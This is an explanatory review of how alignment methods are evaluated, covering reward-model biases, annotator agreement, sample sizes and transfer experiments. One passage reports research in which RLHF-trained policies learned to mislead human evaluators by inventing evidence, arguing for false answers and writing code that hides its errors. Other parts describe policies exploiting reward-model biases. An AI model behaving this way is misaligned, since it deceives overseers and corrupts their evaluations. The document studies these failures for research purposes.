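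A more relevant test would apply several alignment methods to the same base model, collect human comparisons of the resulting policies on new prompts, and check whether the proxy measures the same differences between methods as the human comparisons do. Frick and colleagues collected roughly this kind of human vote, but their policies differed in the reward model used for training, and they used the votes to study which metrics predict success in RLHF. Testing a proxy on a handful of methods is also imprecise, since five methods give only ten pairs to rank. A researcher interested in a particular comparison may learn more by using a small set of human labels to estimate the proxy's bias on the policies being compared.

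## What reward models overvalue and overlook

Differential bias arises when one method's responses contain more of something that the evaluator scores wrongly, such as padding, technical vocabulary or stereotypes. A correlation between such a feature and the score doesn't prove bias, because longer answers, for example, may also be better. To test for bias, a researcher has to vary the feature while keeping quality as constant as possible, or compare the scores with human judgements of the same responses.

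### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF was just added length. They trained policies with PPO in three settings: general questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as labels (Stack), and conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD). They sorted the responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of the SFT and PPO policies within each band. Any gain within a band must come almost entirely from something other than length.

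| Setting | Longer response preferred in the data | Correlation of length with reward | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the reward gain from PPO. That estimate is rough because few PPO answers were as short as the SFT model's. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two models' answer lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained among answers of similar length.

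Human annotators favored longer answers much less strongly than the reward model did. Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most training pairs. When the models made confident predictions, right or wrong, they mostly scored the longer response higher.

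The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length. Policies trained this way beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. Language models prompted to simulate human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of the time.

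### Padding, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five features by rewriting responses. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce that feature. The researchers compared these two versions so that any traces of GPT-4o's editing would be in both. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Paid annotators judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

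Reward models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. They preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They also preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs.

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, at 89.5%, but this was hardly an error when judged against human choices. People chose the version with more structure about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only around 15% of pairs. The section on human annotators discusses whether people are right to like lists so much.

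Average rates can hide disagreement about flattery. People chose the more flattering version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. LLM judges chose the more flattering version 75–85% of the time, so replacing a reward model with an LLM judge may introduce a bias toward flattery that the reward model did not have.

Human annotators agreed with each other more about some features than others. The reported agreement rates imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. So although annotators preferred the shorter version overall, they often disagreed about individual pairs.

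Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. This resembles the result for length, where a slight tendency in the labels became a strong one in the scores. But imbalanced labels can't explain every case, since RLHF also amplified lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, where the labels did not favour them.

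### Rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged

A reward model should rank two responses the same way after both have been paraphrased. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* with 28 changes to response pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of reward model accuracy. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typos, and others were artificial, such as ten quotation marks around each text. They designed the changes to preserve which response was better, so they reused the original labels instead of collecting new human ratings.

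They also trained their own standard reward model. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on coding and mathematics. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each area. Much of the average drop therefore comes from stranger edits that a real policy would seldom produce.

The benchmark's mathematics pairs were flawed because the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy could drop from more than 95% to 73%. Part of the original accuracy therefore came from recognising the format rather than judging the mathematics. A reward model that relies on this cue would give higher scores to an alignment method that had taught its policy to box its answers.

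Rankings of reward models were also unstable. Of the seven scalar reward models tested, all near the top of RewardBench, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

### Stereotypes

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored short texts from existing social bias datasets. In one dataset, StereoSet, each item has a context, a continuation that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it. Both continuations make sense, so the choice between them is a fairly direct measure of bias.

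Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs and 58% of the occupation pairs, but only 43% of the race pairs and 40% of the religion pairs. The religion figure rests on 78 pairs and could be due to chance. The model's overall rate of 51% looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 significantly favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the reverse in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven opposed it.

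A second dataset, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. The same Skywork model scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher 65% of the time. ArmoRM-8B was almost even, at 51% for the female version, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, at 67%, of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. So a good result on one test of gender bias doesn't rule out bias on another.

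A high benchmark score doesn't ensure that a reward model avoids stereotypes. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but had no statistically significant correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). Even the correlation for race mostly reflected differences between families of base models.

These measurements depend on the wording of the prompt. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher 59% of the time, but only 45% once the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. It also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotypical one 56% of the time under the original wording, but only 13% under the new wording. The study used the datasets' own labels instead of new human ratings, and it did not test whether biases on single sentences carry over to full responses or to trained policies.

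On contested questions, there may be no single human preference for a reward model to match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting them to adopt a group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

### Regressing scores on features of the text

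Rewriting tests one suspected bias at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead estimated many at once. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in a public set of 160,800 human comparisons from Anthropic for 19 features, such as whether a text was harmless, eloquent or positive in tone. The researchers then fitted the regression

score = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error,

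where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The term α differs from pair to pair and absorbs the effect of the shared prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

They applied this to a small open reward model before and after training it on the comparisons. Training raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model still favored eloquent text, but less strongly. These coefficients measure associations, and a feature missing from the list of 19 can distort the coefficients of features that tend to occur with it.

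After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, down from 43%. These pairs came from its training dataset, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the disagreement. Revel and colleagues attribute it partly to noisy or ambiguous labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ordered correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ordered wrongly both times.

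Mistaken labels could explain that pattern, but so could a bias that the two models share. The rate of disagreement is not unusual, since the much larger Llama model that Le and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons disagreed with 27% of the held-out labels.

In a further test, a language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone, with the aim of keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. If the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response rose by 13%.

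### What a reward model cannot check

Some errors arise because the reward model lacks information that a careful human would use. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that a company trained to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones while building an AI companion. Training it on replies without the surrounding conversation led to outputs that sounded human but did not make sense in context.

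To correct this, the developers changed the training data to make context matter. They took human conversations and replaced the last reply with a machine-written one. They also swapped the final user messages of two conversations while leaving the replies in place, so that a reply could not be judged by its style alone. Zhang and colleagues mention the failure only briefly, as an observation from development, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

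Giving a scalar reward model the conversation doesn't help when the information it needs is outside the text. The model can recognise a false claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but it can't look up today's exchange rate or check whether a cited court case exists, so an invented citation in the right format may score as well as a real one.

Code has a similar problem. In one reWordBench example, the task is to write a function that returns only the integers in a list. The correct program returns the filtered list, while the wrong one builds the filtered list but returns the original. The two programs look almost alike, but running both on a list with one number and one word would reveal the mistake. A reward model has to predict what the program does from its text. Generative reward models can reason through the steps before scoring, which may catch a short error like this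 one, but they are still predicting unless they have a tool that runs the code.

A reward model that favors confident wording can bias a comparison of alignment methods. A method that makes a policy sound more certain, but no more accurate, may raise the policy's score under the reward model without improving results when someone checks the facts or runs the code.

### Why the errors grow on unfamiliar prompts

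A reward model learns how strongly a cue such as length correlated with quality in its training data. That correlation can weaken or reverse on other prompts, but the model still scores responses as if it held.

Suppose a reward model is trained on questions that need detailed explanations, where each extra 100 tokens improves an answer by 0.5 points on average. The reward model learns to add 0.5 points per 100 tokens, which is correct on average for these questions. On new questions that need a short answer, each extra 100 tokens makes the answer 0.2 points worse, but the reward model still adds 0.5, so it overrates length by 0.7 points per 100 tokens. If one policy writes 130 tokens more than another, which is the gap between the PPO and SFT policies on WebGPT, the reward model overrates the longer answers by about 0.9 points relative to the shorter ones.

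The numbers are invented, but human preferences do vary in this way. One RewardBench prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response just names a dolphin and a shark, while the rejected response is a longer sentence that lists three kinds of animal. Jargon may help an expert but confuse a beginner, and a list suits a recipe better than a condolence letter.

A second effect is plausible but less certain. If a reward model knows little about a subject, it may give a good and a bad answer similar scores for content, so that the overall score depends mostly on style. Singhal and colleagues evaluated each policy on the kind of prompt it was trained on, so their results don't show how large either effect is on unfamiliar prompts.

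### How far corrections help

Researchers can reduce known biases either when scoring responses or when training the reward model. The simplest correction for length bias is to compare only responses of similar length, as in the analysis by bands. This reduced PPO's measured gain from 0.89 to 0.48 points on Stack and from 0.94 to about 0.25 points on RLCD.

Another approach is to estimate the effect of length on the evaluator's choices and subtract it. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does this with a regression. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, its responses are 100 tokens longer than the reference's, and the regression estimates that 100 extra tokens add 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.41, so subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

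Correcting for length can remove real differences in quality, such as when one method's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning. The correction is also unreliable when nearly all of one method's answers are longer than the other's, because few answers can then be compared at equal length.

Correcting the training data for length bias has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

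Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, so that the reward model learned not to reward that feature. They trained a separate version of the model for each feature.

| Feature | Change in preference for the exaggerated version (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
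| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The extra training clearly improved agreement with people only on vagueness and jargon. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy barely changed. For lists and flattery, the reward models had not been choosing the exaggerated version more often than people did, so the extra training made them choose it too rarely. The improvements may be smaller on ordinary text, because GPT-4o wrote the exaggerated responses for both training and testing.

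Wu and colleagues used a more general correction. They trained a reward model on rated responses and paraphrases of them, with the loss

(score − rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)².

The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, and from 20.7 to 15.8 on coding and mathematics. Most of these changes were not paraphrases, so the training also helped with kinds of edits it had not included. However, accuracy on the original hard chat pairs dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety prompts, the new model was more consistent but less accurate, even on the changed pairs (73.1% against 75.3%).

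Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, which served either as the final output or as fine-tuning data. An LLM judge preferred the outputs obtained with the new reward model to those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests a later training method on the same set of changes.

A correction for named biases leaves unnamed ones because it uses only the features that someone thought to measure. The evaluator's error on a response can be written as

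error = b₁ × length + b₂ × jargon + … + everything else.

Controlling for length removes the part of the reward model's score that depends on length. If the model also favours low-perplexity text, as Clymer and colleagues found, that bias remains unless it varies with length. Training on paraphrases reduces more of the remaining bias, but it doesn't remove a preference that persists when the text is reworded, such as one for confident false claims.

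Optimisation can also make the remaining biases matter more. If a reward model is corrected so that longer answers no longer raise the score, a policy trained against it still scores higher for any other feature the model overrates, and may learn to produce that feature instead. Checking the proxy's results against human comparisons of the same policies shows the effects of unidentified biases as well as known ones.

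## Human annotators as the standard of comparison

Researchers usually call a proxy wrong when it disagrees with human annotators. How serious the disagreement is depends on which of three standards they have in mind:

- the labels of particular annotators, who work under written instructions and often a time limit
- the considered judgement of informed people who have time to check the response
- the actual quality of the response, such as whether a program works

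Suppose a policy writes a program that fails on large inputs. A student who tries two small inputs approves it, but an experienced programmer who reads it carefully finds the bug. A reward model that scores the program highly agrees with the student and is still wrong about the program. With everything on the same scale,

proxy score − quality = (proxy score − annotators' rating) + (annotators' rating − considered judgement) + (considered judgement − quality).

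Comparing a proxy reward model with human annotators measures only how much their judgments differ. A reward model can make that difference small by copying the annotators' mistakes, so close agreement doesn't show that its judgments are correct.

The last difference has no meaning for some prompts. For example, one birthday poem is better than another only because informed readers think it is.

### How often annotators agree

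Published agreement rates vary widely. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that annotators in the InstructGPT study agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, and that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63%. In the paper's own evaluation, which used 100 prompts for helpfulness and 100 designed to provoke harmful responses, human annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time and with GPT-4 91% of the time.

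Much of this variation probably comes from how different the two responses in a pair are. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in Anthropic's public comparisons. They trained ten reward models and measured the strength of each preference by the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. They then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. GPT-4 matched the original label in 96% of the 500 pairs with the strongest preferences, but in only 54% of pairs with an average gap near zero. In one training pair with a near-zero gap, both responses ask a user who wants a running routine nearly the same follow-up question.

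In the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the rejected response, GPT-4 matched the original label only 16% of the time. Many of these labels are probably mistakes. In a similar training pair, the label ranks the reply "That's a tough one" above a paragraph of advice on studying. But GPT-4 and the reward models may also share a bias, for example against short replies.

A good proxy can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between annotators as the upper limit. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs, while a proxy that always picks the better response agrees with an annotator on 80%. A proxy that agrees with annotators on 68% of pairs is only as accurate as a single annotator.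 By the same formula, if annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, a perfect proxy would match about 84% of their labels. But if annotators share a mistake, they agree more often without being more accurate.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who label pairs at random still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person had given out the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

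The 91% agreement with GPT-4 is not corrected for chance, but other results from Wang and colleagues show how much the correction could matter. In one comparison on harmlessness, GPT-4 gave the new policy 69% wins, 28% ties and 3% losses, and people gave it 72%, 22% and 6%. Chance agreement would be 0.69 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.22 + 0.03 × 0.06, or 56%, so 91% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.80. In a more even comparison on summaries, chance agreement would be 41%, and the same 91% would mean a kappa of 0.85.

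Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the difficulty of the pairs. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. They agree on 75% overall if there are equal numbers of each, and on 85% if there are three easy pairs for every hard one. If chance agreement is 50% in both cases, kappa rises from 0.5 to 0.7 although the annotators are no more consistent on either kind of pair. An agreement rate is therefore only useful for a planned comparison if it was measured on pairs of similar difficulty, ideally from the same policies and prompts.

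The choice of measure also matters when one label is rare. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers whether responses contained each of ten kinds of error. They used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement among the workers. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement for a yes-or-no label as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to factual errors taking more work to find than refusals, which are obvious.

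That explanation is plausible, but the rarity of refusals may also contribute. If two annotators each label 5% of responses as refusals at random, they agree on 90.5% of responses, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.90. In a later experiment in the same study, the refusal rate under ordinary instructions was 3.5%, so a high AC1 for refusals is weak evidence that annotators can recognise them.

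### Do annotators and proxies rank policies alike?

Agreement on single pairs does not show whether annotators and a proxy would rank whole policies the same way. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this. They used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against each of four reward models. Three postgraduates and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' responses with the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, and a larger reward model, Starling-34B, scored them.

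| Training reward model | Human annotators: win / tie / loss (%) | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | Mean Starling-34B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 | −7.5 |

If a tie counts as half a win, all three evaluators rank the policies in the same order. But there are only four policies, and even a mediocre evaluator could detect the gap between the middle two. The top two are harder to separate. Annotators gave each of them wins in 80% of comparisons, and on one set of helpfulness prompts Starling-34B scored the Pythia-trained policy higher.

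Liu and colleagues chose Starling-34B as an evaluator after plotting reward-model scores against human scores. They found reasonable consistency for Starling-34B and poor consistency for GPT-J, an older reward model, but they report no correlation coefficient. They also divided each test set into five parts and plotted the average for each part, which hides disagreement about individual responses. All of the responses came from PPO-trained Alpaca, so the plot does not show whether the evaluator is biased toward particular alignment methods.

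The human scores were quick impressions. Liu and colleagues expected each annotation to take about 20 seconds, although the criteria included accuracy and completeness.

They also report high accuracy for Starling-34B on a cleaned version of Anthropic's data, but this measures agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels, rather than with people. GPT-4 reversed 29% of the original labels among the training pairs that the researchers kept, and 45% on one of the test sets.

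Annotators and proxies can also differ in how often they call ties, as they did when comparing a trained policy with its base model in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. The three non-expert annotators called ties on 34%, 39% and 47% of the 150 pairs. With ties excluded, the trained policy won 85% of comparisons by human majority and 83% by LLM majority, so people did not favour the base model more than the LLM judges did. These totals do not show whether people and LLM judges preferred the same responses.

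### What annotators overlook

Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators rate the overall quality of 900 responses and another group mark the errors in them, to find out which errors matter to annotators. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. In a regression of quality on errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less. A single preference label may therefore fail to reflect a difference in accuracy between two methods.

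Asking annotators about accuracy separately helps only partly. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression probably influenced their answers to the specific questions.

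A confident tone had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a subset of 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses, perhaps because these were shorter and made fewer claims. But the researchers knew what the experiment was testing, so their labels are not an independent standard.

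Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Better responses may sound more assured, so this correlation does not show that annotators reward assertiveness for its own sake.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for lists, which raises the same question. If the standard is what annotators choose, a reward model that favours lists as often as they do is right. But a list is easy to skim, which helps an annotator who has many pairs to judge and may not help someone who needs the answer. Asking people to choose between two versions cannot show whether they prefer the list because it is easier to skim or because it is more useful. A better test would measure whether readers understand more, or make fewer mistakes in a task, after reading the list.

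### When a policy learns to convince annotators

Annotators' mistakes matter more when training exploits them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The correct answer was itself a careful human judgement, decided by a vote of three to five readers with no time limit. In the second, the policy wrote a Python program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average, which is a standard closer to actual quality.

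The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, they recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which policy had produced each response.

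| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Change in annotators' error rate | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

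All changes are in percentage points. Correctness barely changed, so the annotators' differential bias in favour of the trained policy was almost as large as the gain in approval. In the first row, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two options. The reward model in that row was trained on labels from people with no time limit, so careful training labels did not prevent the problem.

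Annotators' comments suggest how the trained policies became more convincing. On the reading task, the policies selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some incorrect programs passed every test the annotators wrote.

The programming experiment also shows how a proxy can agree with annotators for the wrong reason. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that annotators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with annotators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between annotators (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A researcher who chose an evaluator by its agreement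 with these annotators would pick the two easy tests over the full set, even though passing the full set is much better evidence that a program works.

The policies were small and the tasks were hard to check quickly, so the effect may differ in size for other models or everyday questions. The result is still strong evidence that annotators' approval can rise without any real improvement.

### When people want different things

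*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements in preference data into four classes, of which only one, annotation errors, consists of mistakes. The other three are unclear tasks, differences over style, and differences over refusals. When a task is unclear, such as a request for "something about Paris", one annotator may reasonably prefer a short history and another a list of sights.

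Suppose 60% of annotators choose the first of two responses. All the annotators may be unsure, each choosing the first response 60% of the time, or 60% may firmly prefer the first and 40% the second. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same score gap, about 0.4, in both cases. Asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, because unsure annotators often change their answers, while those with firm preferences do not.

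When groups of annotators have consistently different preferences, the ranking of methods depends on how many annotators come from each group. Suppose experts prefer method A to method B in 70% of comparisons, and beginners prefer A in 40%. With equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of the time. If 80% of annotators are beginners, A wins only 46% of the time and B ranks first. Both results are valid, but a developer building a product for beginners should use the second. A proxy that reproduces the result from the even split would be wrong for that product's users, even though it matches its own annotators.

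### Annotators on unfamiliar prompts

New prompts can also be unfamiliar to the people who judge them. An annotator who can compare travel tips may not be able to compare two explanations of a tax rule. If annotators make more random mistakes on new prompts, a policy can appear to generalise worse than it does.

Suppose a policy's response is truly better than the reference in 65% of comparisons, on familiar and new prompts alike. If annotators judge 90% of the familiar comparisons correctly, the measured win rate is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 62%. If they judge only 70% of the new ones correctly, the measured win rate on those is 56%. The annotators' errors alone produce this generalisation gap of 6 points. Having a second annotator judge some comparisons of each kind would help to detect the problem, because the two annotators would agree less often on the new prompts, but it would not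 detect mistakes they share.

### How many comparisons a human study needs

Human evaluations are often too small to detect the differences between alignment methods. Suppose method A truly wins 55% of comparisons with method B. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

independent comparisons. A true win rate of 60% needs only about 190. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so an observed win rate of 55% is compatible with anything from 45% to 65%.

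These figures exclude ties. If annotators call ties on 40% of pairs, as the human majority did in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, a study needs 1,300 pairs to get 780 that aren't ties. That paper's 150 pairs were enough to detect its large difference between policies, but would probably have been too few to detect a small one.

Several ratings of the same pair also do not count as independent comparisons. If their correlation is 0.6, 300 ratings spread over 100 pairs provide only about as much information as 136 independent ones. For estimating a win rate, it is usually better to pay for more prompts than for more ratings per prompt, although measuring agreement requires some repeated ratings.

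The standard a researcher chooses determines how much annotator time is needed. At 20 seconds each, 780 judgements take a little over four hours. At ten minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues allowed for each program, they take 130 hours. Even with ten minutes per program, their annotators missed many of the errors.

### When to use a proxy, an annotator or an expert

A proxy may be more accurate than a hurried non-expert when the task requires patience more than judgement. A short program can count words or check a required format without the mistakes people make when they are tired. A reward model trained on many annotators' choices can also average out their random mistakes. But when a proxy and annotators disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Showing that the proxy is more accurate requires either prompts with known answers or labels from people who had the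 time and knowledge to check.

Non-expert annotators are a good standard when they resemble the intended users and can judge the response by reading it, as with tone, clarity or the appeal of a story. Their judgement is much weaker evidence when a response depends on facts they do not know or cannot check in the time allowed. Adding more non-experts would not solve this, because a majority vote keeps the mistakes that most of them make.

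Evaluating a response that contains a drug dose, a legal citation or a long program requires an expert or a direct check, such as looking up the source or running the code. Even then, the check should cover what matters to the comparison. A program can pass all its tests and still have a bug, and a doctor who confirms that a dose is right has not judged whether a frightened patient would understand the explanation.

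## What experiments on new prompts show about alignment methods

In a transfer experiment, researchers train policies on prompts from one source and test them on prompts from another. The results can show which alignment method gives the best responses on the new prompts, or which loses the least quality between the original prompts and the new ones. These are often different methods. Most published experiments rely on a language model's judgments, which people have checked only on a small scale.

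### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues ran the earliest experiment discussed here, and the only one in which people scored all the policies. They tested their Reddit-trained policies on news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a public set of stories with short reference summaries. Annotators rated each summary on a seven-point scale.

The policy trained with human feedback scored clearly higher than one that had only supervised training on Reddit summaries. It came close to a policy of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter. Annotators gave longer summaries credit for covering more of the article, so the comparison may understate how well it did.

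The annotators also rated the first three sentences of an article above its reference summary. The later studies compare policies against these reference summaries, so a policy can beat the references without summarising especially well.

The experiment covers one shift and compares only two kinds of training, so it can't show how DPO or best-of-n sampling would have transferred.

### Win rates, gaps and head-to-head comparisons

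*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on two tasks. All the policies in the main experiments came from LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 was the judge.

For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on CNN/DailyMail, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. For instruction following, they used policies released with AlpacaFarm, a public framework for testing alignment methods. They tested these policies on new instructions generated in the same way as the training set, on AlpacaEval, and on a harder set of "sequential instructions" that each ask for several connected steps. One asks for a history of the Cold War, an explanation of its outcome and a discussion of its significance.

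They measured performance in three ways:

- the win rate against a reference response
- the generalisation gap in that win rate
- the win rate of one policy against another, head to head

Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on summaries, followed by PPO and then SFT. On instructions, PPO had the highest, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. Both rankings were the same on familiar and new prompts. A developer who chose the best method on familiar prompts would therefore also have chosen the best one for new prompts in the same task. But using the summary results to choose a method for instructions would have led them to best-of-16 instead of PPO.

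PPO's advantage is much smaller when measured by the generalisation gap. All three methods lost similar amounts of win rate on news articles, and their gaps on AlpacaEval were also about equal. PPO lost much less than SFT only on the sequential instructions.

In head-to-head comparisons with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 each did about 3.5 points better on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that both generalise better than SFT even where the gaps are equal. Yet in their discussion section, they say PPO generalises similarly to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. The public versions of the two test sets have 1,033 and 805 prompts. If the researchers used all of them, the margin of error is about four points, so a 3.5-point change falls within it.

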